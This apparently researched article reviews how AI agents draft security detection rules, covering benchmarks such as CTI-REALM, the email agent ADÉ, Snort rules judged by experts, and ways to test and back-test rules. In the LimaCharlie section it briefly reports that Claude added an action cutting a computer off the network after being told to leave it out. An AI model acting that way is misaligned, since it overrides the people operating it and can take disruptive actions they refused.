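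If a judge keeps objecting that a rule's conditions are too broad, the drafting model can also narrow them so far that the rule misses the attack. SIGMERGE has no such judge, but its rule for the malware Gootloader was still too narrow.

### One run in detail

Chakraborty and colleagues published a shortened log of Claude Opus 4.6 working on the `at` rule. The task already told the agent to look for shell commands piped into `at`, so it did not have to find that behaviour in a report. The agent worked as follows.

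| Step | What the agent did | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Listed the report topics and log tables, searched ATT&CK | Technique T1053, scheduled tasks |
| 2 | Fetched reports, searched existing Sigma rules, read the columns of `DeviceProcessEvents` | Reports on cron, a different scheduler, and no rule for `at` |
| 3 | Fetched another report, searched the rules again, looked at sample rows | Elastic's report, which covers `at` |
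| 4 | Searched the rules again, ran a first query | The existing rule *Scheduled Task/Job At*, and launches of `at` in the logs |
| 5 | Searched for commands piped into `at` | Specific patterns in the command lines |
| 6–9 | Refined the query | Three variants of the attack |
| 10 | Combined the variants in one query | Ten matching rows |
| 11 | Checked the format of its answer | No errors |

The three variants were a command piped into `at`, a file of commands passed to `at` with the option `-f`, and `at` started through another program. The agent was right to look for all three, because a rule for the pipe alone would miss the other two. Its Sigma rule then tried to cover them with these conditions:

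```yaml
Image|endswith: '/at'
CommandLine|contains|any: ['| at ', 'at -f', '-c at']
```

Both lines have to match the same record, and of the three strings only `at -f` normally appears in the command line of `at` itself, so the rule would catch the variant with a file and miss the piped command that the task asked for. The first line resembles the existing rule from step 4, which matches every launch of `at`. If the agent started from that rule, adding the second line made it worse. Sigma also has no `any` modifier, so a strict converter would reject the rule.

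The agent missed these mistakes because it never tested the Sigma rule. All its queries were in KQL, and none of the eight tools listed in the benchmark converts Sigma into KQL. The check in step 11 covered only the format of the answer. The agent did test the KQL query, which was instead too broad because it also matched every launch of `at`.

The run earned a reward of 0.552 out of 1. Chakraborty and colleagues divide the reward into ten points. The agent received 3.37 of the 3.5 points for research, which covers finding a relevant report, the right technique and the right table, and running queries, but only 2.65 of the 6.5 points for the rule and the query. The query had an F1 score of 0.35. A model judge that read only the text gave the Sigma rule 0.61, a generous score for a rule that misses the piped command.

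The research may also have mattered less to the rule than its share of the points suggests. When Chakraborty and colleagues took the threat reports away from five models, the quality of the models' detections fell by at most 0.07 on a scale of 0 to 1. The drop was probably small because the task descriptions already contained the most important facts.

### Choosing a design

| System | Starts from | What it can check the draft against |
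|---|---|---|
| *LLMCloudHunter* | A report on a cloud attack | Whether the rule converts |
| *ThreatPilot* | A report | Syntax errors |
| AutoSigma | A report | A model judge's criticism |
| SIGMERGE | Shell commands in a report | Public catalogues, for the description only |
| RulePilot | A description of the wanted rule | Live Splunk logs |
| Sigma-Hunter | An analyst's hints | Nothing, until the analyst tests it |
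| ADÉ | One malicious email | That email and past mail |

Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues, who are promoting a rival system, criticise *LLMCloudHunter* for writing its rules in one pass, without validating them, and for depending on a detailed report. They do not discuss how the simpler design makes review easier. If a rule contains only what the report contains, a reviewer can trace each condition back to a sentence. There are also fewer rules to read. On the same set of cloud reports, *LLMCloudHunter* averaged 8 rules per report and AutoSigma averaged 21, so a team with little time for review might reasonably prefer *LLMCloudHunter*.

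Planning and testing cost little compared with an analyst's time. RulePilot took 78 seconds and about six cents to produce a rule, while a single request to the same model, GPT-4o, took 12 seconds and about one cent. Giving an agent access to live logs is a larger obstacle, because querying them sends some of their contents to the model, and often to the company that hosts it.

Sigma-Hunter is for organisations that cannot allow this, such as military units whose networks have no outside connection. Davaslioglu and Kompella trained small models on 6,130 examples made from Sigma's public rules, and the models run on the organisation's own computers. However, the analyst has to supply much of the detail, as in the tests, where each prompt included the log source, the field names and some of the values to match. General-purpose models most often make mistakes in choosing these. Small models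 are also weaker at reading reports. When Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues ran AutoSigma on a local model of about the same size, its rules included 56% of the indicators in the APT41 reports, compared with about 95% for hosted models.

*Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025) describes ADÉ, the agent that writes rules for the email security company Sublime Security. ADÉ starts from a malicious email instead of a threat report. It examines the sender, links and attachments, and searches the company's existing rules for similar ones. It then drafts a rule, checks its syntax, tests it on the email and runs it over past mail. Other agents review the matches for false positives and look for conditions in the rule that an attacker could easily evade, such as an exact match on a domain name. ADÉ revises the rule in response.

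This gives the agent a real example that the rule must match, which most threat reports do not provide. But one email is a small sample, and the rule may fit details that the attacker will change in the next message. Bertiger and colleagues point out that Sublime's rule writers draw on much broader data. Somebody also has to catch the first email, whereas a report can warn an organisation about an attack that has not reached it yet.

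### A company's workflow

After its failed attempt in 2023, mnemonic built a new workflow with newer models. Reports arrive from a supplier such as the security company CrowdStrike, or an analyst submits one by hand. An agent reads each report, consults ATT&CK and a catalogue of mnemonic's data sources, and lists behaviours worth detecting. It then compares each behaviour with the existing rules, which it queries through an MCP server, a standard interface that lets models use outside tools and data. Few of the research systems make this comparison, which matters because a second rule for the same behaviour adds alerts without catching more attacks.

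In mnemonic's example, an intruder logged in to a FortiGate, a type of firewall, with an existing administrator account. The intruder then turned on a packet sniffer, which records network traffic, to capture LDAP messages. Computers use LDAP to look up accounts in a company's directory, and the messages can contain passwords. The agent described the behaviour, the logs needed to detect it and the likely false positives. It then drafted a rule that searches the firewall's event log for sniffer commands aimed at the LDAP ports. An analyst reviews each draft before it goes further.

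The company credits much of the improvement to what it calls skills, which are written instructions for a recurring task, packaged with the tools and checks it needs. One skill manages the drafting and calls others for steps such as selecting the right events or writing tests. Chakraborty and colleagues found some support for this approach. Written guidance from experts raised a small model's score for identifying ATT&CK techniques from 0.22 to 0.44, but the model ran no more queries than before.

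This account comes from mnemonic, which sells security services. The company warns that a draft can be based on a misreading of the report, be too general, or look plausible but flood analysts with false positives. It gives no figures for how often these problems occur or how many drafts its analysts reject.

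## How good agent-written rules are

Without such figures from companies, the quality of agent-written rules has to be judged from research tests. A few of these tests run the rules on recorded attacks. In most, an expert, a syntax checker or another language model checks the rules without running them.

### Emulated attacks in CTI-REALM

CTI-REALM, the benchmark that includes the `at` task, runs the agent's queries on real telemetry. Chakraborty and colleagues chose 37 public threat reports and detection guides and carried out the attacks described in them on Linux machines, in Microsoft's Azure cloud, and on Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS), which runs software in isolated containers. The logs cover one to three days and mix traces of the attacks with harmless background activity. The main version of the benchmark has 50 tasks, with 25 on Linux, 17 on AKS and 8 in the cloud.

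The reward for each task runs from 0 to 1 and combines five scores:

| What earns the points | Weight | Method of scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a relevant report and explaining why it fits | 0.125 | Model judge |
| Naming the right ATT&CK techniques | 0.075 | Overlap with an expected list |
| Looking at the right log tables | 0.10 | Overlap with an expected list |
| Running at least two successful queries | 0.05 | Yes or no |
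| Quality of the Sigma rule and the KQL query | 0.65 | F1 score for the query, model judge for the Sigma rule |

The figures for the `at` run imply that the query makes up about three-quarters of the last score.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested 16 configurations. Some were the same model with a different reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model works through a problem before it acts. These are seven of them:

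| Configuration | Total | Research steps (of 0.35) | Rule and query (of 0.65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.637 | 0.266 | 0.372 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.624 | 0.287 | 0.337 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.587 | 0.278 | 0.310 |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 0.572 | 0.235 | 0.337 |
| GPT-5, low effort | 0.541 | 0.204 | 0.337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.419 | 0.193 | 0.225 |
| o4-mini | 0.360 | 0.167 | 0.193 |

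Even the best model earned only 57% of the points for the rule and the query, shown in the last column. These scores rank the models differently from the totals. Claude Opus 4.5 beat GPT-5 overall, but their rules and queries scored the same, even with GPT-5 on low effort. Opus 4.5 got its lead from the research steps. For instance, it ran at least two successful queries on 92% of tasks, while GPT-5 on medium effort did so on 38%. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the Claude models' higher totals to better use of tools. For a team that only cares about the finished rule, the last column is more relevant than the total.

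With only 50 tasks, many of the gaps between scores could be due to chance. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 0.56 to 0.71. Medium effort scored higher than high effort in all three GPT-5 generations, which Chakraborty and colleagues suggest is because the models overthink. But the differences were only 0.01 to 0.02, less than the standard error of either score.

Scores also varied widely between tasks. In repeated runs on 25 of the tasks, Opus 4.6 scored anywhere from 0 to 0.94. Across all the models, the average total score was 0.585 on Linux, 0.517 on AKS and 0.282 in the cloud. All eight cloud tasks were hard and had several steps, while the Linux set included many attacks that a single log record reveals. The benchmark therefore can't show whether cloud logs are inherently difficult or whether the models struggle with long attacks in any environment. In one cloud task,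 an administrator creates a protected container for accounts, which limits who can manage them, and then adds users to it. Administrators do both things legitimately, so the query has to connect the two events without flagging ordinary administration.

Chakraborty and colleagues later tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, and reported that the top three scores now ranged from 0.624 to 0.685. Opus 4.5 scored 0.624, so 0.685 must be the new model's score. Microsoft calls this a substantial improvement, but it is only 0.05 higher than Opus 4.6's score. The announcement gives only the total, so the gain may have come from the research steps. Stronger models have appeared since and would presumably score higher.

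### What the CTI-REALM scores leave out

To compute the F1 score, a program compares each row that the agent's query returns with a set of regular expressions that describe the attack. The row counts as a correct detection if every pattern matches. In a task about attackers who read the clipboard, a row counts as correct if a shell launched the clipboard program `wl-paste`, `xclip` or `xsel`. A row would also count as correct if an employee's own script had used `xclip`.

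Benign triggers like this one, the largest group of alerts at the supercomputing centre, therefore can't lower an agent's score in CTI-REALM.

The short logs are a related problem. A rule that raises no false alerts in three days could still average as many as one a day over a longer period, four times what the company with 1,000 rules could handle from each. The background activity also comes from a test environment, which is quieter and more uniform than a company's network. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that they could not reproduce a production SOC.

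The agents also develop their queries on the same logs used to score them. Unlike Teuwen and colleagues' workshops, this setup has no unseen recordings to expose a rule that misses variants of the attack, so a query that matched only the exact commands the researchers typed could get full marks. A good score shows that an agent can find an attack in unfamiliar tables and separate it from the surrounding records, which is a large part of the job, but not that the rule would catch an attacker who used different commands.

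Chakraborty and colleagues tested whether threat reports help by removing the report tools from five models. Total scores fell by 0.077 to 0.150, but the quality of the rules hardly changed. Most of the drop, and all of it for Opus 4.6, came from losing the points for finding a report, which an agent can't do without the tools. Those points were worth about 0.08 to 0.11 to these models. The paper nevertheless concludes that the reports are essential for good detections. Its conclusion also gives a much smaller benefit from the tools, 0.019 to 0.038, which does not match its own table.

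### An agent's rules against human rules

Bertiger and colleagues made the most direct comparison between an agent and human experts. They tested ADÉ, Sublime Security's agent, by removing detection rules written by the company's staff, one at a time, from the collection ADÉ can search. For each removed rule, they gave ADÉ one malicious email that the rule would have caught and asked for a new rule. They then ran both rules on about 45,000 emails that Sublime had received for analysis over 14 days, and labelled the relevant ones by hand as malicious or harmless.

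| What the rule detects | Human rule: caught / false | ADÉ's rule: caught / false |
|---|---|---|
| Business fraud with a mismatched reply address | 1,557 / 1 | 35 / 0 |
| PDFs that ask the reader to phone a scammer | 756 / 9 | 31 / 0 |
| Fake voicemail notices | 304 / 40 | 6 / 0 |
| Scripts hidden in an image inside an attached email | 276 / 0 | 239 / 0 |
| Fake photo shares | 231 / 9 | 202 / 0 |
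| Messages posing as the Coinbase exchange | 33 / 2 | 116 / 16 |
| Five other rules | 188 / 5 | 111 / 0 |
| All eleven | 3,345 / 66 | 740 / 16 |

Both sets of rules had a precision of about 98%, but ADÉ's caught only about a fifth as many malicious emails. Most of the shortfall comes from the top three rows, where the human rules caught 2,617 emails and ADÉ's caught 72. On the other eight rules, ADÉ's caught 668 and the human rules caught 728, although the Coinbase rule skews this comparison in ADÉ's favor.

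The most likely reason is that ADÉ worked from a single email, while the human authors aimed to catch a whole kind of behaviour. This difference matters most for business fraud, which takes many forms. ADÉ did much better on attacks with a fixed mechanism, such as a script hidden in an image, but its rule there was still too specific. It required the recipient's own address to appear inside the attachment, presumably because it did so in the sample. The human rule has no such condition and matches a longer list of suspicious script fragments.

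ADÉ can also write a rule that is too broad. The Coinbase rule caught more than three times as many malicious emails as the human-written one, but it produced all 16 of ADÉ's false positives. A reviewer might still prefer it, because Sublime's rules normally pass a message on for further checks instead of blocking it.

The summary score that Bertiger and colleagues use captures little of this. It averages a rule's precision with the share of its matches that are attacks no other rule catches. It ignores how many attacks the rule finds, so ADÉ's voicemail rule, which caught 6 emails, scored 0.92, while the human rule, which caught 304, scored 0.83. They leave out recall because nobody knows how many attacks a live system misses. That is a fair reason in general, but in this test the human rule's catches give at least a minimum for the number of attacks.

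They also computed a brittleness score from the text of each rule. Exact matches on details such as addresses and domain names raise the score, and conditions on behaviour lower it. ADÉ's rules and the human rules both averaged 69 out of 100. But a rule can avoid exact addresses and still require an unusual combination of features. ADÉ's voicemail rule scored as slightly less brittle than the human one but caught 2% as many attacks.

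Bertiger and colleagues list 18 held-out rules but report results for only 11. All the emails had come in for analysis, so probably a much larger share were malicious than in an ordinary inbox, which would raise every rule's measured precision. The harmless emails probably also looked more suspicious than average, which would lower precision. The researchers work for the company that sells ADÉ, although the results are not especially flattering to it.

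Each rule cost $2.55 in model fees on average, and ADÉ needed one to three attempts to get the syntax right. At that price, a team could give the agent several samples of the same attack, or ask for a broader rule and retest. Bertiger and colleagues list broadening ADÉ's rules as future work.

### Experts on rules for network traffic

Experts can notice a missing variant or a misunderstood protocol just by reading a rule. In *Beyond the Syntax*, Di Filippo, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked ten experts to judge rules that models had written for the network tool Snort. The models worked from a description of a network and the known flaws in its devices, sometimes with published exploit code, rather than from a threat report.

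The researchers first tried 27 open models, which anyone can download and run. When Snort rejected a rule, their software sent the error back to the model for correction. The models wrote 2,871 rules that looked like Snort rules, and 1,863 (65%) were valid after any corrections. The large models did best. Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), reached 87% overall, and the paper reports success rates of up to 90%. Models with fewer than 4 billion parameters produced no valid rules.

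The correction step mattered a great deal, because in one test network only 22% of Llama 3.3's rules were valid at the first attempt. Syntax errors are the easiest to fix this way, since Snort reports them but gives no error when a valid rule matches the wrong traffic.

The experts then read rules from DeepSeek-R1 70B, the top-ranked model, and accepted 37.5% of them as correct for the network in question. If all ten experts judged the same four rules, as the study's design suggests, that is 15 of 40 verdicts. The researchers had already removed rules with obviously made-up content, so an unfiltered sample would probably have had a lower acceptance rate.

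Most objections were that the rules match too much. One expert wrote that a rule would "only give false positives". Another pointed out that a rule meant to catch an attack on SMB, a Windows file-sharing protocol, didn't check that the traffic was SMB version 1 or where in the message the suspicious bytes appeared, so ordinary file transfers could set it off. The statistics support this complaint. Most of the generated rules relied on matching a piece of text, and they usually had three to five options in their body, while rules in public collections tend to use more to narrow the match.

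Other mistakes were factual. One rule monitored port 22 for a product that uses port 2222. Another detected SMB traffic but carried a message about SSH password guessing, which would have misled an analyst. On average, the experts rated the work needed to make a rejected rule usable at 4.25 out of 5. One thought an engineer would have to research the vulnerability from scratch before repairing the rule, in which case the draft would save hardly any time. Another thought one rule needed tuning rather than rewriting.

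The "logic hallucinations in 12% of cases" in the paper's abstract come from an automatic count of two easily spotted errors, internet addresses that are not in the network and references to flaws unrelated to the network. The count would miss the wrong port and the mislabelled SMB rule. The rate was 2.8% when the models had no exploit code and 12.9% when they had it. Di Filippo and colleagues suspect that the models copied example addresses from the exploits, lost track of longer inputs, and took some addresses from Snort rules memorised in training. Exploit code also raised the share of syntactically valid rules from 67% to 75%.

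The researchers contacted 137 people for the panel and used the answers of ten. Only four of the ten had at least three years' experience with such systems, and one worked as a detection engineer. The four more experienced participants rejected 11 of the 16 rules they judged. Less experienced participants found it harder to spot problems when the network was large, so the overall 37.5% may be too high. But the panel was recruited partly from people who had published papers in this field, so it was not a random sample of SOC staff. Nobody ran the rules on traffic to see whether the experts were right.

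The models were also weaker than the best available. DeepSeek-R1 dates from January 2025, and the study included no commercial models. One of today's best models would very likely know which port a product uses, but it might still write rules that are too general. Narrowing a rule requires knowing what harmless traffic looks like, and the models in this study had no traffic to look at.

The experts also tried the software and gave it 67 out of 100 on a standard usability questionnaire, which is about average. When asked about letting the system deploy its own rules, they rated their trust at 2 out of 5 on average. They valued the tool that tests rules in Snort and the one that finds exploit code more than the rule generator.

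### Valid syntax and resemblance to human rules

Many papers on rule generation report that a converter accepts a high share of their rules. *LLMCloudHunter* reports that 99.18% of its rules converted into Splunk queries. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues measured 94% for the same system when they compared it with AutoSigma, which reached 100% with a hosted model. These percentages are too close to 100% to help anyone choose between systems.

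Davaslioglu and Kompella examined how well a rule's syntax predicts the quality of its detection logic. They took 188 Sigma rules that their own models had not seen in training and asked eight models to reconstruct each one from a description and some hints. A program scored syntax from 0 to 10, and a model judge compared the detection logic with the original rule.

| Model | Syntax | Detection logic | Overall |
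|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-Hunter (Mistral version) | 9.29 | 8.04 | 8.17 |
| gpt-oss:20b | 9.08 | 7.83 | 7.88 |
| Llama 4 | 9.09 | 6.98 | 7.36 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7.64 | 3.83 | 5.28 |
| Mistral without the extra training | 3.84 | 3.56 | 4.61 |

Llama 4 and gpt-oss:20b had nearly the same syntax score but differed by almost a point in detection logic. Gemma 3 wrote mostly well-formed rules with poor logic. For example, the original rule in one task detects `curl.exe`, a program for fetching files from the web, when somebody uses it to read a local file through a `file:///` address. Sigma-Hunter included both conditions. The rule from gpt-oss:20b kept only the `file:///` part, so it would match any program that opens a local file this way. Both rules had perfect syntax, but the judge gave the second 5 out of 10 overall.

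The comparison is less informative about Sigma-Hunter itself, because the models only had to assemble a rule from the details in the prompt. That is also why most of them scored close to 10 for choosing the right log source. Training raised the Mistral model's score from 4.61 to 8.17, but its lead over gpt-oss:20b is only 0.29.

Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues also compared AutoSigma's output with human-written rules for 20 reports on cloud attacks. With a hosted model, AutoSigma produced equivalent detection logic for 83% of the human rules, compared with 74% for *LLMCloudHunter*. It also wrote about 12 rules per report that had no human counterpart, while *LLMCloudHunter* wrote 2. The researchers describe these extra rules as new discoveries but did not run them on telemetry, so some may be useful and others may only add noise.

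AutoSigma's rules included 95% of the indicators in the APT41 reports, compared with 18% for ChatGPT without the extra steps. AutoSigma was more thorough, but an indicator counts as covered if it appears in any rule, even if it will soon be out of date. AutoSigma's rules also mentioned about 91% of the ATT&CK techniques in the reports, compared with 20% for ChatGPT. A technique counts if a rule lists it, whether or not the rule would detect it.

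Another of their measures, BERTScore, uses a language model to compare the meaning of two texts. AutoSigma's rules scored 0.76 for similarity to the APT41 reports, and ChatGPT's scored 0.72. It is unclear what the 0.04 difference means for detection, since the rule for `curl.exe` and its broken version would both read as faithful to a report about the technique. Ghaffarzadegan and colleagues leave tests on live alerts to future work.

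The evidence for SIGMERGE is somewhat better. Cai and colleagues compared it with 16 other methods on 23 measures and tried its rules in ten case studies with real security systems. The maintainers of Sigma's public collection also accepted four new rules it produced. Unlike a similarity score, their acceptance shows that people outside the research team read the rules and thought they were worth having. But four rules show only that the system can produce good ones. A team would also want to know how many drafts it has to read for each rule it keeps.

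### What a model judge can establish

Most of these studies use a model judge at some point, because experts are expensive and labelled telemetry is rare. A judge can detect faults that are visible in the text, such as a missing condition, a title that describes a different attack, or the loss of half of the original's logic, as with `curl.exe`. It can check thousands of rules in an afternoon.

A language model judge is less reliable for measuring how good a rule is. To choose a model for their expert panel, Di Filippo and colleagues held a tournament in which a judge compared rules from each pair of models and picked the better one. Most of the models got similar scores, and using newer judges made little difference. The judge did prefer larger models to very small ones, which agrees with the other evidence. But the experts then rejected most of the rules they saw from the winner, DeepSeek-R1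 70B. The tournament could only show that its rules were better than those of the other models.

Judges also have trouble with facts that the rule does not contain. The faulty Sigma rule for `at` got 0.61, and the judge in CTI-REALM would have needed to know how Linux records a pipeline to mark it down. A stronger model might know that, and better judges will find more errors of this kind. But the number of harmless events a rule would match is better measured by querying the SIEM, which takes less effort than having a judge estimate it.

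The judge may also have been biased towards its own style, because in both studies it was one of the models being tested. The judge was gpt-oss:20b in the Sigma-Hunter study and GPT-5-Mini in CTI-REALM. Neither model came first, so any such bias did not decide the ranking, but it could have shifted the scores. Davaslioglu and Kompella say that their scores are suitable for comparing models and do not replace expert validation. Chakraborty and colleagues had security researchers review a sample of the judge's verdicts and report that the researchers agreed with the judge, but do not say how often.

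A better check would test the judge on rules with known results. Bertiger and colleagues have 22 such rules, 11 from ADÉ and 11 written by people, and report the number of real and false matches for each. If a judge that sees only the text gives higher marks to the rules that did better on the emails, its rating of a new rule is some evidence of how well that rule will work. If it rates the two voicemail rules about the same, as the brittleness score did, it should not decide which rules go live.

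### The quality of public human rules

It would be unfair to hold agents to a standard that human authors do not meet. Sublime's experts set a high standard because they maintain their rules and see a constant flow of real attacks. Many teams also download rules published by strangers, which vary much more in quality.

*Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen, 2026) collected 8.4 million YARA rules from 1,853 public GitHub repositories. Only about 94,000 of the rules were distinct. The paper then examined 14,595 rules that appeared in at least three repositories. These rules scored an average of 99.4 out of 100 on an automated check for errors and bad practice.

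They also ran the rules on 4,026 malware samples and 2,000 harmless files. Many rules matched nothing, and others matched far too many files. A widely copied rule for Base64, which encodes data as text, raised 1,337 false positives and was among the slowest. A rule that looks for a common Windows function raised 372. A rule called `SierraBravo_Two`, which combined specific code patterns with a check on the file's structure, caught a lot of malware and raised no false positives. Like the syntax scores for the models, the program's score did not distinguish good rules from bad ones.

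A rule for one malware family will match nothing if the sample collection does not include that family, which explains some of the rules without matches. Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville and colleagues therefore calculated detection figures only for rules with at least one match. The samples came partly from an archive of well-known malware, which may not represent current attacks. But neither limitation accounts for the rules that matched hundreds of ordinary files. Those rules had been copied into several collections, and nobody had removed them.

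Rules also spread slowly. The median delay between a rule's first appearance and its arrival in another repository was 4.2 years, and a typical repository had not changed for more than two years. A team that relies on these collections may therefore get rules for outdated threats. Such a team could be better off with a mediocre rule that an agent drafts on the day a report comes out, provided somebody checks it for false positives.

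This comparison does not apply directly to Sigma, whose main collection has maintainers who review submissions, or to the rules that companies write for themselves. It is still relevant to agents because their models learn from public rules, which may be the source of the addresses that Di Filippo and colleagues found in the wrong networks. An agent that imitates these rules will also copy patterns from rules that nobody tested.

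## Testing a rule before it is used

Even Sigma's main collection, where maintainers review submissions, has little systematic testing. Virkud, Wang and Bates (2026) found in *Credible Threat Detection* that reviewers evaluated rules informally and that some contributors were inexperienced. User feedback prompted much of the later tuning. A team that puts an agent's draft straight into use would likewise rely on its own analysts to find the faults.

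Six tests can find many of those faults before release:

| Test | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | Rules the SIEM cannot run | Rules that run but match the wrong activity |
| Log and field check | Rules that search data the organisation does not have | Conditions that no real event meets |
| Replay of the attack | Rules that do not fire on the attack | False alarms and other forms of the attack |
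| Back-test | False alarms on everyday activity | Harmless activity that happens rarely |
| Variants | Rules that fit only one form of the attack | Forms that nobody thought of |
| Query cost | Queries that are too slow or expensive | Slowdowns at busier times |

A rule that can never match anything produces no alerts in a back-test, so the team has to see the rule fire on an attack before drawing conclusions from a month without alerts.

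### Syntax

Claude Opus 4.6's Sigma rule for `at` uses a modifier that does not exist. Removing the modifier would let the rule pass a syntax check, but the rule would still miss the piped command.

A rule that converts successfully can still miss the attacks it was written to detect. In *From Attack Simulation to SIEM Rule*, Maiorano (2026) uses software that fills in templates, without a language model, to write rules that detect malicious prompts sent to chatbots. All 17 rules converted for both Splunk and Elasticsearch, but the first version, which looked for keywords, matched none of 50 harmful prompts that had not been used to write the templates. A second version, which looked for more general patterns, matched 30 of the 50 in Maiorano's own software but only 15 in a real SIEM. Maiorano attributes the drop to a workaround that made the rules compatible with that SIEM. The later tests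 should therefore run the converted query in the system that will use it.

### Logs and fields

In *Schrödinger's Detection*, a talk at the cloud security conference fwd:cloudsec, Rajendran (2026) described a Sigma rule that was live in a SIEM for nine months without firing. The rule was meant to detect intruders giving themselves extra permissions in Amazon's cloud, but it queried a field that does not exist in CloudTrail, Amazon's log of account activity.

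Rajendran and colleagues built a checking program, sigma-lens, and ran it on more than 2,000 cloud rules from Sigma's and Elastic's public collections. About one in three had significant defects. That count includes rules that work but miss most realistic variants of an attack, and probably some that the checker flagged by mistake, so it is not the share of rules that can never fire. Their talk also covered fields that language models had invented.

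*Enterprise SIEMs are detecting only 21 percent of threat techniques* (BetaNews, 2025) describes a study by CardinalOps, which sells software for managing detection rules. The company studied hundreds of live SIEMs with more than 13,000 different rules. It estimated that, on average, 13% of the rules could never fire because of problems such as misconfigured log sources and missing fields.

These mistakes are easy to make because each system renames the fields it collects. *Detection Engineering* (2024), a guide from the open-source investigation tool Velociraptor, describes how Elastic's software maps logs to its own naming scheme. Sigma's `CommandLine` field is `process.command_line` in Elastic and `ProcessCommandLine` in Microsoft's tables. KQL, Microsoft's query language, reports an error if a column does not exist, but a Splunk search for a nonexistent field usually finds nothing.

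A field can also exist but be empty, or contain data from only some of the machines. For the `at` rule, this query checks for both problems:

```
DeviceProcessEvents
| where Timestamp > ago(7d)
| where FileName in~ ("sh", "bash", "dash")
| summarize Launches = count(),
            WithCommand = countif(isnotempty(ProcessCommandLine)),
            Machines = dcount(DeviceName)
```

If `Launches` is zero, the SIEM receives no records of shells starting, and the rule cannot fire. If `WithCommand` is much lower than `Launches`, many records lack the text that the rule searches. If `Machines` is 60 on a network with 100 Linux servers, the rule probably does not cover the other 40.

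The same kind of check works for values, such as the invented internet addresses that Di Filippo and colleagues counted. But it does not show whether the conditions make sense together. The query from Wang and colleagues that required one event name to have two different values would pass, because the field and both values are real.

### Replaying the attack

In a replay, the team carries out the attack on a test machine that sends its logs to the SIEM, then checks whether the rule fired. Atomic Red Team's one-line test is enough for the `at` rule, but the tester should run it both from a program and in an open terminal, because the rule fires only when the test is run from a program.

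SCYTHE, which sells attack-simulation software, publishes 140 Sigma rules and software that runs an Atomic Red Team test for each rule before its release. Replays are also worth repeating, because log formats change. A talk at Blue Team Con (2026), a conference for defenders, warned that these changes break working rules without anyone noticing the missing alerts.

Running live malware is a harder test of a rule. *Threat Hunting to Detection Engineering, Part 2* (Botelho, 2026) describes a trial that LimaCharlie, a security company, ran on its own platform, so this is a vendor's account. Claude was given a malicious Windows file, an archive that silently unpacked four more files and launched three of them. It examined the file without running it and wrote eight rules. Claude then set up a Windows machine in Microsoft's cloud, installed LimaCharlie's monitoring software and ran the malware.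 Four rules did not fire. Claude investigated and revised the rules, and all eight fired on the next run. The rented computing cost about $0.36, not counting the Claude subscription.

The four failures are more informative than the eight successes, because Claude had based the rules on a detailed analysis of this very file. Claude also revised the rules after seeing what the file did and then tested them on the same file, which makes the successes weaker evidence. Testing the rules on a related sample that Claude had not seen would show whether they detect more than this one file. Botelho also ran the same prompts several times and never got the same output twice, so a team has to test each draft, even when an earlier draft from the same prompt passed.

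A replay should also check what the rule does after it matches. In LimaCharlie's format, a rule includes a response. LimaCharlie describes a case where Claude added an action that cut the computer off from the network, after being told to leave it out. A test that only checked for a match would have passed that rule.

### Back-testing, and what a clean result proves

Replaying an attack cannot show whether a rule raises false alarms. The `at` rule searches for the text `| at ` anywhere in a shell's command line, so it would also match a script that emails the message "Disk 91% full | at 02:00" to an administrator. An attack test is unlikely to include such a script, but it might appear every night in a month of past records.

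When a back-test does find matches, somebody has to look at them, as some may be real attacks that nobody noticed. When it finds none, the team needs to know how much that proves. Suppose the rule matches each harmless event with probability `p`. The chance that it matches none of `n` independent events is `(1 − p)` multiplied by itself `n` times. To find the largest `p` that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set that chance to 5%:

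```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / n        (because ln(1 − p) ≈ −p when p is small)
```

So with 95% confidence, the rule matches no more than about 3 in every `n` harmless events. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Bertiger and colleagues ran the rules from their email agent, ADÉ, over about 45,000 emails, and ten of the eleven rules produced no false positives. Even if all 45,000 emails had been harmless, each of those ten rules could still produce up to 67 false alerts per million emails. For a company that receives 200,000 emails a day, that is about 13 false alerts a day from one rule. Some of the test emails were malicious, so the actual upper limit is higher. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but this test is too small to confirm that.

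*Set an Exploit to Catch an Exploit* (Shoaib, Suh and colleagues, 2026) presents Encore, software that turns published exploit code (a program that attacks a specific flaw) into detection rules without using a language model. Encore's most specific rules raised no alerts on 27,081 harmless web requests, but that result is still consistent with a rate of up to about 111 false alerts per million.

It is often simpler to count days. A rule with no false alerts in `T` days probably averages no more than `3/T` a day, provided that the days are typical:

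| Clean back-test | Highest plausible rate of false alerts |
|---|---|
| 7 days | 1 every 2.3 days |
| 12 days | 1 every 4 days |
| 30 days | 1 every 10 days |
| 90 days | 1 every 30 days |

The company with 1,000 rules and 40 staff hours a day for alerts could handle about one false alert from each rule every four days. To show that a rule stays within that limit, it would need to test the rule on 12 days of data without a false alert. LimaCharlie sells a service in which an agent tests new rules on the last week of each customer's telemetry, which would be too short to show this even if a rule raised no false alerts.

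The calculation also assumes that the rule was finished before the test. LimaCharlie's agent keeps adjusting a rule to remove false positives until the rule is ready. If the agent adds an exclusion for every harmless match in a week of records, the rule will match nothing harmless when tested on that week, so the clean result proves very little. Tuning on one period and testing on another solves this problem. Even then, if an agent submits many drafts, some bad ones will pass by luck. Of 100 rules that each match 67 in a million harmless emails, about five would match none in a test on 45,000.

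Events are not independent either, because logs contain repeats. If the 45,000 emails include 2,000 copies of the same newsletter, they are weaker evidence than 45,000 unrelated emails.

The most serious gap in a back-test is activity that doesn't occur during the test period. Suppose auditors run a script once a year that pipes a harmless command into `at` on every server to check whether ordinary users can schedule jobs. A 30-day back-test has only about an 8% chance of including the day of the audit. On a network with 400 servers, the rule would pass the back-test and then raise 400 alerts in an afternoon. In blocking mode, it would stop the auditors' commands, and they might wrongly conclude that users can't schedule jobs.

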